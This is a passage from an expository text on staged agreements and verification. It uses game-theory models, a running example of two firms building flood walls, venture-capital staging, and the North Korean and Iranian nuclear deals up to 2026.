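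Atakan and colleagues model an adviser who informs a decision maker that may be biased. The decision maker makes one decision each period, and either side can control how important the decisions are. A biased decision maker has a reason to act unbiased, because the adviser stops giving useful information after seeing a biased decision. This reason is strong only if later decisions matter more than the present one. They show that if the possible bias is large and the decision maker's reputation is poor enough, the best equilibrium for everyone has stakes that rise over time.

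A biased decision maker then behaves much like an unreliable Arden with a 30% first stage. It is indifferent between revealing its bias and waiting, and does each some of the time. Each unbiased decision improves its reputation a little. If its reputation improved faster, the adviser would be unwilling to tell the truth in the current period, and if it improved more slowly, the adviser would be unwilling to tell the truth later.

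The larger the decision maker's possible bias, the smaller the stakes should be at the start and the faster they should grow afterwards, because a strongly biased decision maker needs more at stake in the future to keep from acting on that bias. When the possible bias is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and grow quickly only near the end. Both sides prefer to spread the decisions over as many periods as they can.

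The adviser could design the stages to expose a biased decision maker immediately, but it does not want to. Exposure would end the useful communication between them, and the adviser expects to do better by informing a biased decision maker than by telling it nothing. Like Belmont just below the 47% line, the adviser gains from a bad partner's good behaviour for as long as it lasts. Finding out the truth about a partner is worthwhile only if the party can use the answer to do better.

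*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies repeated advice when the adviser and the decision maker have a known conflict of interest. The decision maker can get its best outcome in some equilibrium, but neither that outcome nor any close to it survives if the two sides can renegotiate. They typically reach a compromise instead.

### Why a good offer does not prove reliability

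Arden might try to avoid the stages by offering terms that only a reliable firm would offer. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, argues that this fails in a one-off contract. In the model, a party makes a promise, receives the other side's contribution, and then decides whether to keep the promise. Li defines a party's commitment power as how much it would lose by breaking the promise. This amount varies between parties, and only the party itself knows it.

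The main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. The investor chooses how much to invest, and the borrower later repays the loan with interest or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her assets and gives them to the investor. A borrower with few assets has little to lose, so she cannot credibly promise to repay much.

If the investor could see the borrower's assets, a borrower with assets of at least 0.75 would offer a rate of 50%, attract an investment of 0.5 and earn 0.25. A borrower with assets of only 0.1 could credibly offer just over 9% and would earn about 0.083. When the assets are hidden, the weak borrower would copy the strong one's 50% offer and default, so the strong borrower cannot simply make that offer.

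Another possibility is that both borrowers offer 50% and the investor puts in less because he knows that some will default. If 80% of borrowers are strong, he invests 0.2. The strong borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the weak one defaults and earns 0.3. But a strong borrower could instead offer a rate just under 20%. If this convinced the investor that she would repay, he would still invest almost 0.2, and she would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would not gain from this offer whatever the investor believed, because she never pays the interest anyway and would receive slightly less money. An investor who realizes this will conclude that the lower offer comes from a strong borrower, so the arrangement at 50% breaks down.

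Li proves that every borrower ends up earning what the weakest one would earn if her assets were known, which here is 0.083. The strong borrower therefore loses two-thirds of what she could have earned. The result holds however rare weak borrowers are, as long as the investor thinks there might be some.

The proof relies on the Intuitive Criterion, an assumption introduced by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps in 1987. It requires the investor to draw the inference just described, ruling out any type of borrower who could not gain from an unexpected offer, provided that another type could. This is a modest assumption in economic theory, but in Li's example it strangely eliminates an arrangement that would make the investor and both types of borrower better off. Real investors may not reason this way about an unfamiliar offer, in which case a strong borrower might keep some of her advantage.

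If Li is right, evidence about a party helps before a one-off contract only if it rules out the worst possibility. For example, if a credit agency publishes only the band each borrower falls into, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of her band. A report that raised the chance that Arden is reliable from 0.6 to 0.9 would not improve the terms Arden could get in a one-off contract. A guarantee would improve them if it ensured that Arden would lose by cheating, even if Arden is unreliable.

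Li contrasts his result with earlier work on repeated relationships, in which a party's private information does affect the contract it gets. He suggests the difference may come from the value of continuing the relationship, or from how those papers choose among equilibria. In the two-stage example, a reliable Arden cannot prove itself with an offer, but it can by honouring a first stage of half the deal, because an unreliable Arden would break that stage rather than wait.

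## Building up commitments that cannot be taken back

Even if Belmont knew exactly what kind of firm Arden was, it might not dare to contribute first. Suppose each firm could spend $10 million on walls around its own tanks. Because most spills would run onto the neighbour's land, each dollar of wall saves its builder 55 cents of damage and saves the neighbour a full dollar. A firm that builds alone therefore loses 45 cents on each dollar it spends. If both spend the full $10 million, each avoids $15.5 million of damage and comes out $5.5 million ahead. Both firms know these figures, and each knows that the other will build only as long as it profits from building.

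A wall is a sunk contribution, meaning its builder cannot get the money back. If Belmont builds first, Arden already has all the protection Belmont's walls can give, and it saves $4.5 million by not building its own. Belmont cannot respond by taking its walls down. If no court will enforce the deal, neither firm builds.

Sunk contributions also lead to hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has spent its money. Belmont's directors feared this would happen once they had built their barriers. Suppose Belmont spends $7 million on pipes that are worth $10 million if Arden lets them connect to its equipment, as it has promised, and $2 million if it does not. Once the pipes are in the ground, Arden can demand payment for its permission, which is worth $8 million to Belmont. If the firms split that evenly, Belmont pays Arden $4 million and keeps $6 million, less than it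 spent. Belmont can foresee this, so it never lays the pipes, and the firms lose a joint gain of $3 million.

### Dividing a large promise

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, first published in 1956 and later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recommends dividing a large promise into smaller ones. In his example, two parties each agree to send $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because each expects this of the other, they may never reach agreement. If they divide the sum into a series of small contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small contribution at a time.

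According to Schelling, many agreements hold only because cheating would lose the parties later agreements worth more than the gain from cheating. Parties with no other business together can create later agreements by dividing their current business into a series of smaller ones. They can also make a few minor bargains for practice before a major one. Schelling suggests that adversaries who expect to negotiate a large settlement should keep some small issues open to practice on.

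He applies the same idea to threats. A recipient may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid if any of it is misused, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe. Dividing the walls into sections helps in the same way. If Arden doesn't build a section, Belmont can respond by not building its own next one, and Belmont loses nothing by this if it expects no more from Arden.

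### A known last stage

Schelling says that each party can keep the other on a short tether to the finish, but this breaks down in the last round. Suppose the firms build in five yearly rounds of $2 million each. In the fifth round, a firm that holds back saves $900,000 and loses nothing, because no round follows. So neither firm builds in the fifth round. Both can foresee this in the fourth round, so holding back then loses nothing either, and neither builds. The same reasoning applies to the third round, the second and the first, so the firms never build at all.

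This is backward induction, working out the last decision first and then each earlier one in turn. An agreement with five thousand equal rounds fails under this reasoning just as one with five does.

Taking turns does not solve the problem. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study two partners who take turns contributing to a project until it is complete. Contributions are sunk once made, and no contract binds either partner to continue. The game has only one equilibrium path in which neither partner makes an empty threat, and on that path they may fail to complete a project that would benefit them jointly. For example, a flood barrier might cost $12 million and be worth $10 million to each of two firms. Neither firm would build it alone, and in such cases neither contributes anything, although together they would gain $8 million.

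Admati and Perry compare this with a subscription game, in which partners pledge money and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost, and find that the outcome is efficient. Parties may therefore not need stages if a third party can hold their contributions in escrow and release them only when everyone has paid in. Stages are more useful for contributions that nobody can hold in escrow, such as work already done or equipment already destroyed.

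### Contributions that shrink without ending

Backward induction works only if there is a last round to start from. Arden and Belmont can avoid having one by making each round of building a fixed fraction of the size of the one before, so that there is always something left to build. If either firm holds back, both stop for good.

Let both firms spend x in some round and r times as much in each round as in the last. A firm that holds back saves 0.45x. It gives up the later rounds, which are worth 55 cents to it for every dollar that each firm spends. With one round a year and a discount factor of 0.9, the firm keeps building if

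0.45x ≤ 0.55x × 0.9r/(1 − 0.9r),

which holds when r is at least 0.5. The rounds can therefore shrink by half each time, but no faster. Each firm spends $5 million in the first year, $2.5 million in the second and $1.25 million in the third. After seven rounds, less than 1% of the walls remains unbuilt.

| Each round, compared with the last | First round | Saved by holding back in it | Later gains lost | Value of the plan to each firm |
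|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4 million | $1.80 million | $2.58 million | $4.78 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.25 million | $2.25 million | $5.00 million |
| 40% | $6 million | $2.70 million | $1.86 million | Neither firm builds |

The savings and losses shrink together, so a schedule that works in the first round works in all of them. The 50% schedule earns the most but leaves no margin for error, because each firm gains exactly as much by holding back as by building. The 60% schedule costs each firm about $220,000 but gives it a clear reason to continue.

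The steps shrink here because a party will take each one only if enough is still to come after it, not because the party becomes harder to convince, as the cautious trader did. With a partner of unknown character, it is better for the stakes to rise instead.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (2000) study schedules of this kind for joint projects with any number of contributors. Everyone contributes at the same time in each round and benefits in proportion to the total, and there may be a bonus when the project is complete. If the contributors are patient enough, the total can approach completion even when each sees only the sum of past contributions and cannot tell who fell short. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, prove that for two contributors and no bonus, Marx and Matthews's schedule is the best in which both contribute equally. They also prove that nobody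 contributes anything if the discount factor, which measures patience, is below a critical level. For the walls, that level is 0.45.

### What holds the end in place

An endless schedule is fragile if we take the theory literally. By the 24th round, each firm would be contributing less than a dollar. If each round cost each firm $10,000 to arrange, the tenth round would not be worth holding. The ninth would then be the last, and by backward induction the whole plan would fail.

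A small penalty at the end solves this. Suppose each firm leaves a deposit with a bank, keeps the interest, and forfeits the deposit if it is the first to fall short. A single exchange of $10 million each would require a deposit of $4.5 million from each firm. With five rounds that shrink from about $5.2 million to $0.3 million, a deposit of about $134,000 is enough. It offsets the gain from falling short in the last round, while in earlier rounds the firms are deterred mostly by the value of the rounds they would lose.

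A bonus for completion can have the same effect if a firm loses it by holding back. For instance, an insurer might cut both firms' premiums once all the walls are up. A small chance that the partner would finish out of honesty could also help.

Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, considers partners who take turns contributing to a project. The only binding promise a partner can make is to pay a certain final amount if that payment would complete the project. Samejima argues that this promise benefits the partner who proposes it, even though it looks generous.

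Without help of this kind, the last part of a deal can be the worst part to leave to trust. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each side benefits only from the other's cooperation, and the benefit jumps when that cooperation is complete. A party that stops just short of completion still receives this benefit if its partner finishes, so it does better by skipping its own last step. As a result, neither side ever finishes. However patient they are, they average at most 0.5 per period, while finishing would give each of them 1.5. Gradual contributions are therefore poorly suited to a deal whose value lies mostly in its last piece, unless each party benefits enough from completing its own last piece.

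### When the schedule levels off early

The walls are a favourable case because every dollar spent on them does the same amount of good. Often the first measures are cheap and the last ones expensive. Lockwood and Thomas show that in such cases, if costs and benefits change smoothly, cooperation rises in every round but levels off below what would be best, however patient the parties are.

In their main numerical example, each side chooses a level of cooperation that it can raise but never lower. Its payoff in each period is

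(other side's level) − (own level)²/2.

Full cooperation is a level of 1 for both sides and gives each a payoff of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best schedule starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. It reaches 0.69 in the tenth round and approaches but never passes 0.8.

Near full cooperation, the parties have little left to gain together, but each can still save a lot by holding back. Moving both sides from 0.9 to 1 would raise each side's payoff by 0.005 per period. A side that stayed at 0.9 while the other moved would save 0.095 per period. The future gains are too small to outweigh that saving, so no schedule can include the last steps.

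When both sides cooperate slightly more, each loses from its own increase and gains from the other's. Lockwood and Thomas's formula puts the ceiling on cooperation where this loss divided by this gain equals the discount factor. In the example, the ratio equals the level of cooperation and the discount factor is 0.8, so cooperation levels off at 0.8.

The loss in payoff is smaller than the shortfall in cooperation. At the ceiling of 0.8, each side earns 0.48 per period, or 96% of what full cooperation would pay. But the sides take a long time to reach that ceiling, and the whole schedule is worth only 80% as much as immediate full cooperation. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from delay. The losses from the delay and from the ceiling both disappear as the parties become more patient.

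Lockwood and Thomas explain these results by how irreversibility limits punishment. If parties can withdraw their cooperation, they can punish a cheat by withdrawing it, and sufficiently patient parties can start at the full level. When nobody can withdraw, a party can punish only by refusing to add more, so it must always have more to add. Lockwood and Thomas credit Schelling as perhaps the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradual steps.

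When both sides contribute, these results count against making each contribution as permanent as possible, though that is the natural response to a distrustful partner. Lockwood and Thomas find that letting each side take back a small share of its cooperation usually helps. A side that cheats can then gain slightly more, but the other side can punish it more severely, and the second effect is stronger. If the parties are patient enough, any reversibility lets them reach full cooperation immediately.

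Some contributions are hard to reverse even if a party wants to. Lockwood and Thomas mention destroying complex weapons, converting a country's cars to unleaded fuel, and scrapping fishing boats to protect a shared fish stock.

Agreements can be gradual for reasons other than irreversibility. Governments cut tariffs step by step under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, although they could have raised them again. Lockwood and Thomas describe several models in which the first cuts change the economy and make further cuts easier to sustain. In a model by Robert Staiger, for example, workers who leave an industry that competes with imports may lose the skills that made them productive there, so the country has less to gain from protecting that industry again.

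### Concessions that strengthen the other side

A party may also hold back because its contribution would increase what the other side gets by walking away. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) assume that either party can leave a negotiation at any time, that each concession raises what the other party would get by leaving, and that leaving wastes some of the joint gain. They show that these conditions alone force the parties to concede gradually.

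Suppose Arden and Belmont are dividing $10 million of savings, and each has offered the other $2 million. Either can call in an arbitrator, who will split the difference between their positions and charge each firm $500,000. Arbitration would now give each firm $4.5 million after the fee, so both would rather settle on $5 million each. But if Arden tries to save time by offering Belmont $5 million at once, the arbitrator would award Belmont $6.5 million, or $6 million after the fee, so Belmont calls the arbitrator instead of accepting.

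If Belmont expects to settle at $5 million soon, Arden can safely raise its offer by up to $1 million before Belmont responds. A $1 million raise would increase Belmont's award from the arbitrator by $500,000, which only offsets the fee. The cost of a breakdown limits how much a firm can safely concede at once, so if arbitration were cheaper and quicker, the firms would have to move in smaller steps.

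Their model also applies to joint projects, where leaving can mean using the contributions so far to build a partial version. A partner that has paid for half of a row of separate wells should expect the other side to be more tempted to leave than if it had paid for half a bridge, because the other side could use those wells alone but could do little with half a bridge.

A similar approach can reduce hold-up when one party invests and the other pays. Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder (2004) consider a seller who would invest nothing in a single exchange because the buyer could fully exploit the investment. The seller can instead make a series of smaller and smaller investments, continuing only if the buyer pays for each one. The buyer pays because it wants the next investment. Total investment approaches the efficient level as frictions in the model, such as delay, become negligible.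 Belmont could likewise lay its pipes in sections, asking Arden to connect each one on the promised terms before Belmont lays the next.

### Why investors pay in rounds

Venture capital is the best-known commercial use of stages. Darwin Neher (1999) explains staging as a defence against hold-up by founders. A new firm depends on what its founder knows, and no contract can force the founder to stay. Suppose an investor puts in $6 million at the start, and the firm will be worth $10 million with the founder but only $1 million without him. The founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller claim. If they split the $9 million difference, the investor gets $5.5 million, which is less than the original investment, and so should not have invested.

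Neher's solution is to release the money gradually. As the work proceeds, the founder's knowledge becomes part of things the investor could use without him, such as prototypes or equipment, which act as collateral for later rounds. A founder who threatens to leave early, when there is little collateral, can put only the first round of money at risk and gives up the later rounds. Unlike the owners of the walls, the investor may be able to commit more as the project advances, because each round makes the investor's claim safer.

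Gompers (1995) examined 794 venture-backed firms. Each round of financing covered a shorter period in industries with fewer tangible assets, more spending on research and higher market values relative to book value. The result on tangible assets fits Neher's theory, because an investor has less to seize when a firm's value lies in ideas.

But Gompers explains the pattern mainly by investors' need to monitor firms and keep the option of abandoning them, and his data do not separate this explanation from hold-up. A better test of Neher's explanation would compare founders whose products are equally uncertain but who differ in how easily an investor could replace them. If fear of hold-up matters, founders who are harder to replace should receive money in smaller rounds.

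### The price of going slowly

Stages give the parties repeated chances to change the plan. *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* (Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert, 2016) studies two partners who contribute to a project over time and jointly decide its size. The more efficient partner prefers a smaller project from the start, and as the work proceeds, its preferred size shrinks while the other partner's grows. They may therefore disagree more near the end than when they signed.

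A party that controls the requirements may also keep raising them. In *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams*, Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2013) consider a manager who sets the requirements a team's project must meet, but can commit to them only when the project is close enough to completion. This is common when quality or design goals are hard to define in advance. As the team progresses, the manager has an incentive to extend the project, probably because a modest target encourages early effort and she can raise the target afterward without losing that effort.

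This is a reason for Arden and Belmont to fix the height and length of the walls before the first round and leave only the timing to later meetings. The firms cannot adjust a fixed plan if they learn something useful, so such a plan suits walls better than research.

Delay costs the firms less if the rounds are closer together. With yearly rounds, the fastest workable schedule is worth $5 million to each firm, compared with $5.5 million if both could build everything at once. Quarterly rounds would raise this to $5.38 million, before the cost of arranging them. But each firm must be able to see what the other has built before the next round begins. The best schedule would be worth $3.14 million to each firm if they could check only every four years, and $0.59 million if they could check only every seven. With eight years between checks, later rounds would be worth so little that neither firm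 would build.

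## Checking compliance before the next stage

A staged agreement such as the wall-building schedule depends on verification, which means checking whether a party did what a stage required.

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on joint principles for disarmament, which the United Nations circulated. The principles called for stages with time limits. The parties would start a new stage only after deciding that they had carried out and verified every measure in the previous one, and only when they were ready to verify the new one. A three-stage treaty outline in United Nations records repeats this rule and also delays the second stage until all militarily significant states have joined.

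The two governments still disagreed about what inspectors should look at. The Soviet Union would let them watch weapons being destroyed but regarded counting the remaining weapons as spying. The United States wanted both, because destroying ten missiles means little if nobody knows how many the owner has left.

### What a check has to show

Suppose Belmont pays Arden in advance to maintain the barriers at Belmont's depots, and each stage is one batch of work. Before paying for the next batch, Belmont needs to know what Arden did and whether it left anything out. Arden's own list of repairs is weak evidence.

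Belmont also needs to know who caused any failure. A barrier may jam because Arden neglected it or because Belmont's own staff damaged it. If inspectors notice 80% of skipped repairs but can prove Arden's responsibility in only half of those cases, Belmont can hold Arden responsible for 40% of skipped repairs.

Belmont needs to detect a breach quickly because Arden keeps earning from the agreement until somebody notices. Belmont should also consider what it could still undo at that point. It loses little from bad work if it checks before paying, but if it checks afterward, it may be unable to recover the money.

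### The largest safe stage

Let x be the price of a batch in millions of dollars. The work costs Arden half the price, so Arden gains 0.5x by taking the money and doing nothing. More generally, let the gain from breaking a stage be b times x. Let d be the probability that Belmont detects the breach and can prove who caused it. Belmont then ends the agreement, and Arden loses its continuation value, V. Arden complies if its gain is no larger than its expected loss:

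bx ≤ dV, or x ≤ dV/b.

With b at 0.5, V at 10 and d at 0.4, the largest safe stage is $8 million. If inspectors could prove responsibility for every skipped repair they notice, d would rise to 0.8 and the limit would double to $16 million. Doubling the value of Arden's future business would have the same effect. Similarly, Rauch and Watson's buyers can monitor a supplier less closely when it has more to lose.

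The limit falls if detection is slow. Suppose Arden's future profits are the same every year, forever, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9. If Belmont discovers a breach only after three years, the profits Arden loses are worth $7.29 million today instead of $10 million. At a detection rate of 0.8, the limit drops from $16 million to about $11.7 million.

Belmont also has to estimate V, and its estimate may be uncertain. If V is between $4 million and $10 million, the limit at the same detection rate is between $6.4 million and $16 million. Directors who want more confidence at higher stakes should use the $6.4 million limit when deciding whether to approve a large batch.

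### Deposits and escrow

In the last stage V is zero, so Arden needs something else to lose, such as a deposit. If it forfeits an amount D when Belmont proves a breach, the limit becomes

x ≤ d(V + D)/b.

For a last batch of $8 million, the deposit has to be at least $5 million if d is 0.8, and $10 million if d is 0.4. The small deposit that made the wall-building schedule work was based on the assumption that each firm would always notice a shortfall. With poor inspections, the deposit would have to be much larger.

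Escrow works differently. Belmont gives the price of the batch to a bank, which pays Arden if the work passes and returns the money if it fails. Arden now risks losing the payment for this batch as well as its future profits, so it complies if

0.5x ≤ d(x + V).

If d is 0.4, this allows batches of up to $40 million. If d is 0.5 or more, batches can be any size, because Arden expects to lose at least as much in payment as it saves on the work.

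| Arrangement | Largest safe stage if d = 0.4 | Largest safe stage if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $8 million | $16 million |
| Payment in advance, breach found after three years | $5.8 million | $11.7 million |
| Payment in advance, with a $5 million deposit | $12 million | $24 million |
| Payment held in escrow | $40 million | No limit |

Escrow gives Belmont a reason to cheat, because Belmont gets its money back if the work fails the check. The inspector should therefore work for neither firm. Sending a forfeited deposit to a charity instead of to Belmont would remove a similar temptation.

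Compliant work can also fail an inspection. Suppose an inspection passes 95% of compliant partners and 30% of non-compliant ones. It catches 70% of breaches, but Arden has a 5% chance of losing its future business even if it complies. With payment in advance, deterrence depends on the difference between the two pass rates, so the limit is 0.65 × 10/0.5, or $13 million. A stricter inspection that caught 90% of breaches but failed 30% of compliant partners would lower the limit to $12 million.

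Arden can also choose where to cheat. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches at the depots they visit but only 10% elsewhere, Arden will cheat elsewhere, so the limit is $2 million rather than the $18 million that a 90% detection rate would allow.

### What Belmont learns from a passed check

Inspections can also change Belmont's beliefs about its partner. Suppose the directors think there is a 60% chance that Arden is complying, and they use the inspection with pass rates of 95% and 30%. If Arden passes, the chance that it is complying rises to

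0.6 × 0.95/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83.

If it passes a second, independent inspection, the chance rises from 83% to about 94%. A failure at the first inspection would have lowered the chance to about 10%. A second inspector who reads the same records and makes the same mistakes adds no information, so the chance stays at 83%.

This reasoning can mislead the directors if they use it to predict what Arden will do in a larger stage. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Arden would comply at any stakes, a 30% chance that it would comply only at low stakes, and a 10% chance that it would break the agreement even at low stakes. After two passes at low stakes, the directors can be about 99% sure that Arden has complied so far, but the chance that it would also comply at high stakes is only about 66%. Further passes at low stakes cannot raise that figure above two-thirds, because a partner that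 complies only at low stakes passes small stages as often as a reliable one.

If Arden complies only at low stakes, it may be responding to the limit. It keeps its word while it would lose more than it gained by breaching, and stops when the stage becomes too large. Belmont can do business with Arden without learning its character, as long as Belmont recalculates the limit before each stage.

### North Korea, 1994 to 2003

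North Korea had a working reactor at Yongbyon and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. On 21 October 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze and eventually dismantle this programme in return for fuel oil and light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, gives the terms in *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

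| Stage | North Korea's part | The United States' part | What each side could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze its reactors and related plants within one month | Begin oil deliveries and reduce trade barriers | North Korea could restart the plants; the United States could restore the barriers but not recover the oil |
| During construction | Keep the freeze and store its spent fuel safely | Supply up to 500,000 tons of oil a year and arrange the new reactors | North Korea still had the spent fuel; the United States could stop work |
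| Before delivery of key nuclear components | Comply fully with its inspection agreement and account for its past activities | Then deliver the components | North Korea could not take back what it had revealed; the United States could hardly recover the components |
| Completion | Finish dismantling the old plants | Finish the new reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Neither side could easily undo its part |

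The oil deliveries were scheduled to start small, at 50,000 tons in 1995, and rise to 500,000 tons a year from 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The agreement postponed some of the most important questions for at least five years. During that time, North Korea did not have to let its spent fuel rods leave the country or allow a special inspection of suspected waste sites, which could have shown how much plutonium it had already made. US intelligence thought North Korea had probably built at least one nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

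The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the IAEA was confident that work had stopped at all five frozen plants. But North Korea would not let the agency apply its safeguards to liquid nuclear waste. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July, 1998* (1998) adds that North Korea refused to reveal where it kept components for two unfinished reactors. In 1999, the IAEA still kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously but found that North Korea's list of records to preserve was incomplete.

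The Clinton administration relied on the order of the stages to deal with these gaps. In the *State Dept Daily Briefing* (1998), a spokesman said North Korea would get no key reactor components until it had cleared up the discrepancies in its account of the past. This order protected the United States at the most dangerous exchange, but it did not help inspectors find activity at sites North Korea had never declared.

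Suspicion about one such site nearly ended the deal in 1998, even though inspectors were satisfied with the freeze at the declared plants. US intelligence had found a large underground facility, and the Arms Control Association reports that lawmakers threatened to stop paying for oil. According to Nuclear Engineering International, North Korea agreed to admit inspectors on the condition that the United States would compensate it if they found nothing wrong. American inspectors visited in 1999 and found empty tunnels.

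North Korea also objected to late oil shipments, delays to the reactors and continuing sanctions. In May 1998 it stopped American work to secure its spent fuel and threatened to reopen the frozen plants, as Diamond (1998) describes in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, so North Korea had less and less reason to expect the benefits of the later stages.

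In October 2002, US officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea disputed this account. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It restarted the reactor, extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

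The largest-safe-stage formula fits parts of this history. The freeze lasted eight years at Yongbyon, where a breach was easy to see, and the secret enrichment happened at other sites, where a breach was hard to see. But the formula doesn't show whether North Korea meant to cheat from the beginning or sought another route to a bomb when the promised reactors fell behind schedule. It may also have valued a bomb more than anything the other side could offer. Whatever its motive, North Korea kept thousands of fuel rods under the agreement and could use them as soon as the inspectors had gone.

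### Iran, 2013 to 2025

The negotiations with Iran began with a small agreement. Iran accepted temporary limits on enrichment, which concentrates the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use, and received modest relief from sanctions. The parties agreed on this interim deal on 24 November 2013, put it into effect for six months from 20 January 2014, and extended it while they negotiated a larger one (IAEA, 2016).

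Iran and the E3/EU+3 (Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the United States, with the European Union) reached the larger agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted a limit of 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant for 10 years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the about 90% needed for a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

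| Stage | Iran's part | The other parties' part | What each side could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Store excess centrifuges, reduce its uranium stock and disable the core of its Arak reactor | Lift the main nuclear sanctions | Iran could reinstall centrifuges and enrich more uranium, but not reuse the old core; the others could restore sanctions |
| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Seek ratification of stronger inspection rules | The EU ends more sanctions and the US government seeks to repeal its own | Both sides could reverse course, though new laws would take time |
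| Termination Day, October 2025 | Continue under the limits that had not expired | The UN Security Council closes its Iran case | The UN would lose its quick way to restore sanctions |

Iran had to act before it received the main benefits. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iran dismantled 12,000 centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Under *Annex V* of the agreement between the E3/EU+3 and Iran, sanctions relief took effect when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished these steps. The IAEA confirmed this in its *January 2016 Board Report*. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini criticised the Board Report as an item-by-item checklist with few details, but accepted that it showed extensive limits in place.

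One clause came close to a pure limit on stage size. If Iran could not buy fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, the other parties would supply uranium enriched to 19.75% in batches of about 5 kg. They would deliver each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or irradiation targets. Five kilograms is far too little for a bomb, so even a complete breach of one stage would have done limited harm.

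The 2015 Iran nuclear deal let inspectors visit Iran's main enrichment plant every day. Electronic seals and enrichment monitors sent them data from inside nuclear sites. They could track uranium ore for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, which made it harder for Iran to supply a secret plant. According to the Arms Control Association, the US director of national intelligence said in February 2016 that the international community could quickly detect changes at declared sites.

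Access to undeclared sites could take longer. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request, a joint commission had another seven, and Iran then had three to comply. Critics feared that Iran could use those 24 days to hide small-scale work. Defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove.

The agreement also set a deadline for responding to a breach. A complaint would spend up to 35 days in dispute procedures unless the parties agreed to an extension. The Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions would return, which was known as snapback. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and Russia or China could not use a veto to stop them from returning.

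The later stages depended more on the calendar. Transition Day would come after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The UN's missile restrictions expired on schedule in October 2023, although Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60%. The parties had departed from the 1961 rule that verification should come before each new stage.

The expiry dates also made Iran's early compliance hard to interpret. A government that wanted only nuclear power would have complied with the limits, but so might one that planned to build a bomb after they expired. Inspectors could establish what Iran was doing in 2017, but not what it planned to do in 2031.

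The agreement began to fail in 2018, when the United States left even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Donald Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal had inspectors to monitor Iran but no comparable means of keeping the United States in. Once American sanctions returned, Iran had much less to lose by breaking its promises. In the earlier example, reducing V from $10 million to $2 million would lower the largest safe stage from $16 million to $3.2 million, even if detection stayed at 80%. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in 2021.

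Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That August, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process to restore UN sanctions. Reporter.gr's *Επαναφέρονται οι κυρώσεις του ΟΗΕ στο Ιράν* reports that the three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, addressed concerns about its uranium and joined talks with the United States. The two sides reached no deal, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

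Iran agreed on 9 September to resume some inspections but cancelled the accord in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about the country's uranium, according to Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025). The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) quotes the United States and three European governments saying that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium. This means inspectors no longer have an unbroken record of where the material is.

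Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes. The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами* notes that the IAEA is supposed to verify such material every month. Inspectors who return will have to reconstruct what happened during the gap, and they may never be able to account for all of it. The lost record will therefore be hard to restore, even if Iran reopens every site.

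### Moving first without an agreement

By November 2026, Iran and the IAEA each wanted the other side to act first. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency asked Iran for gradual measures that would let inspectors return. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister answered that inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war with the United States permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met.

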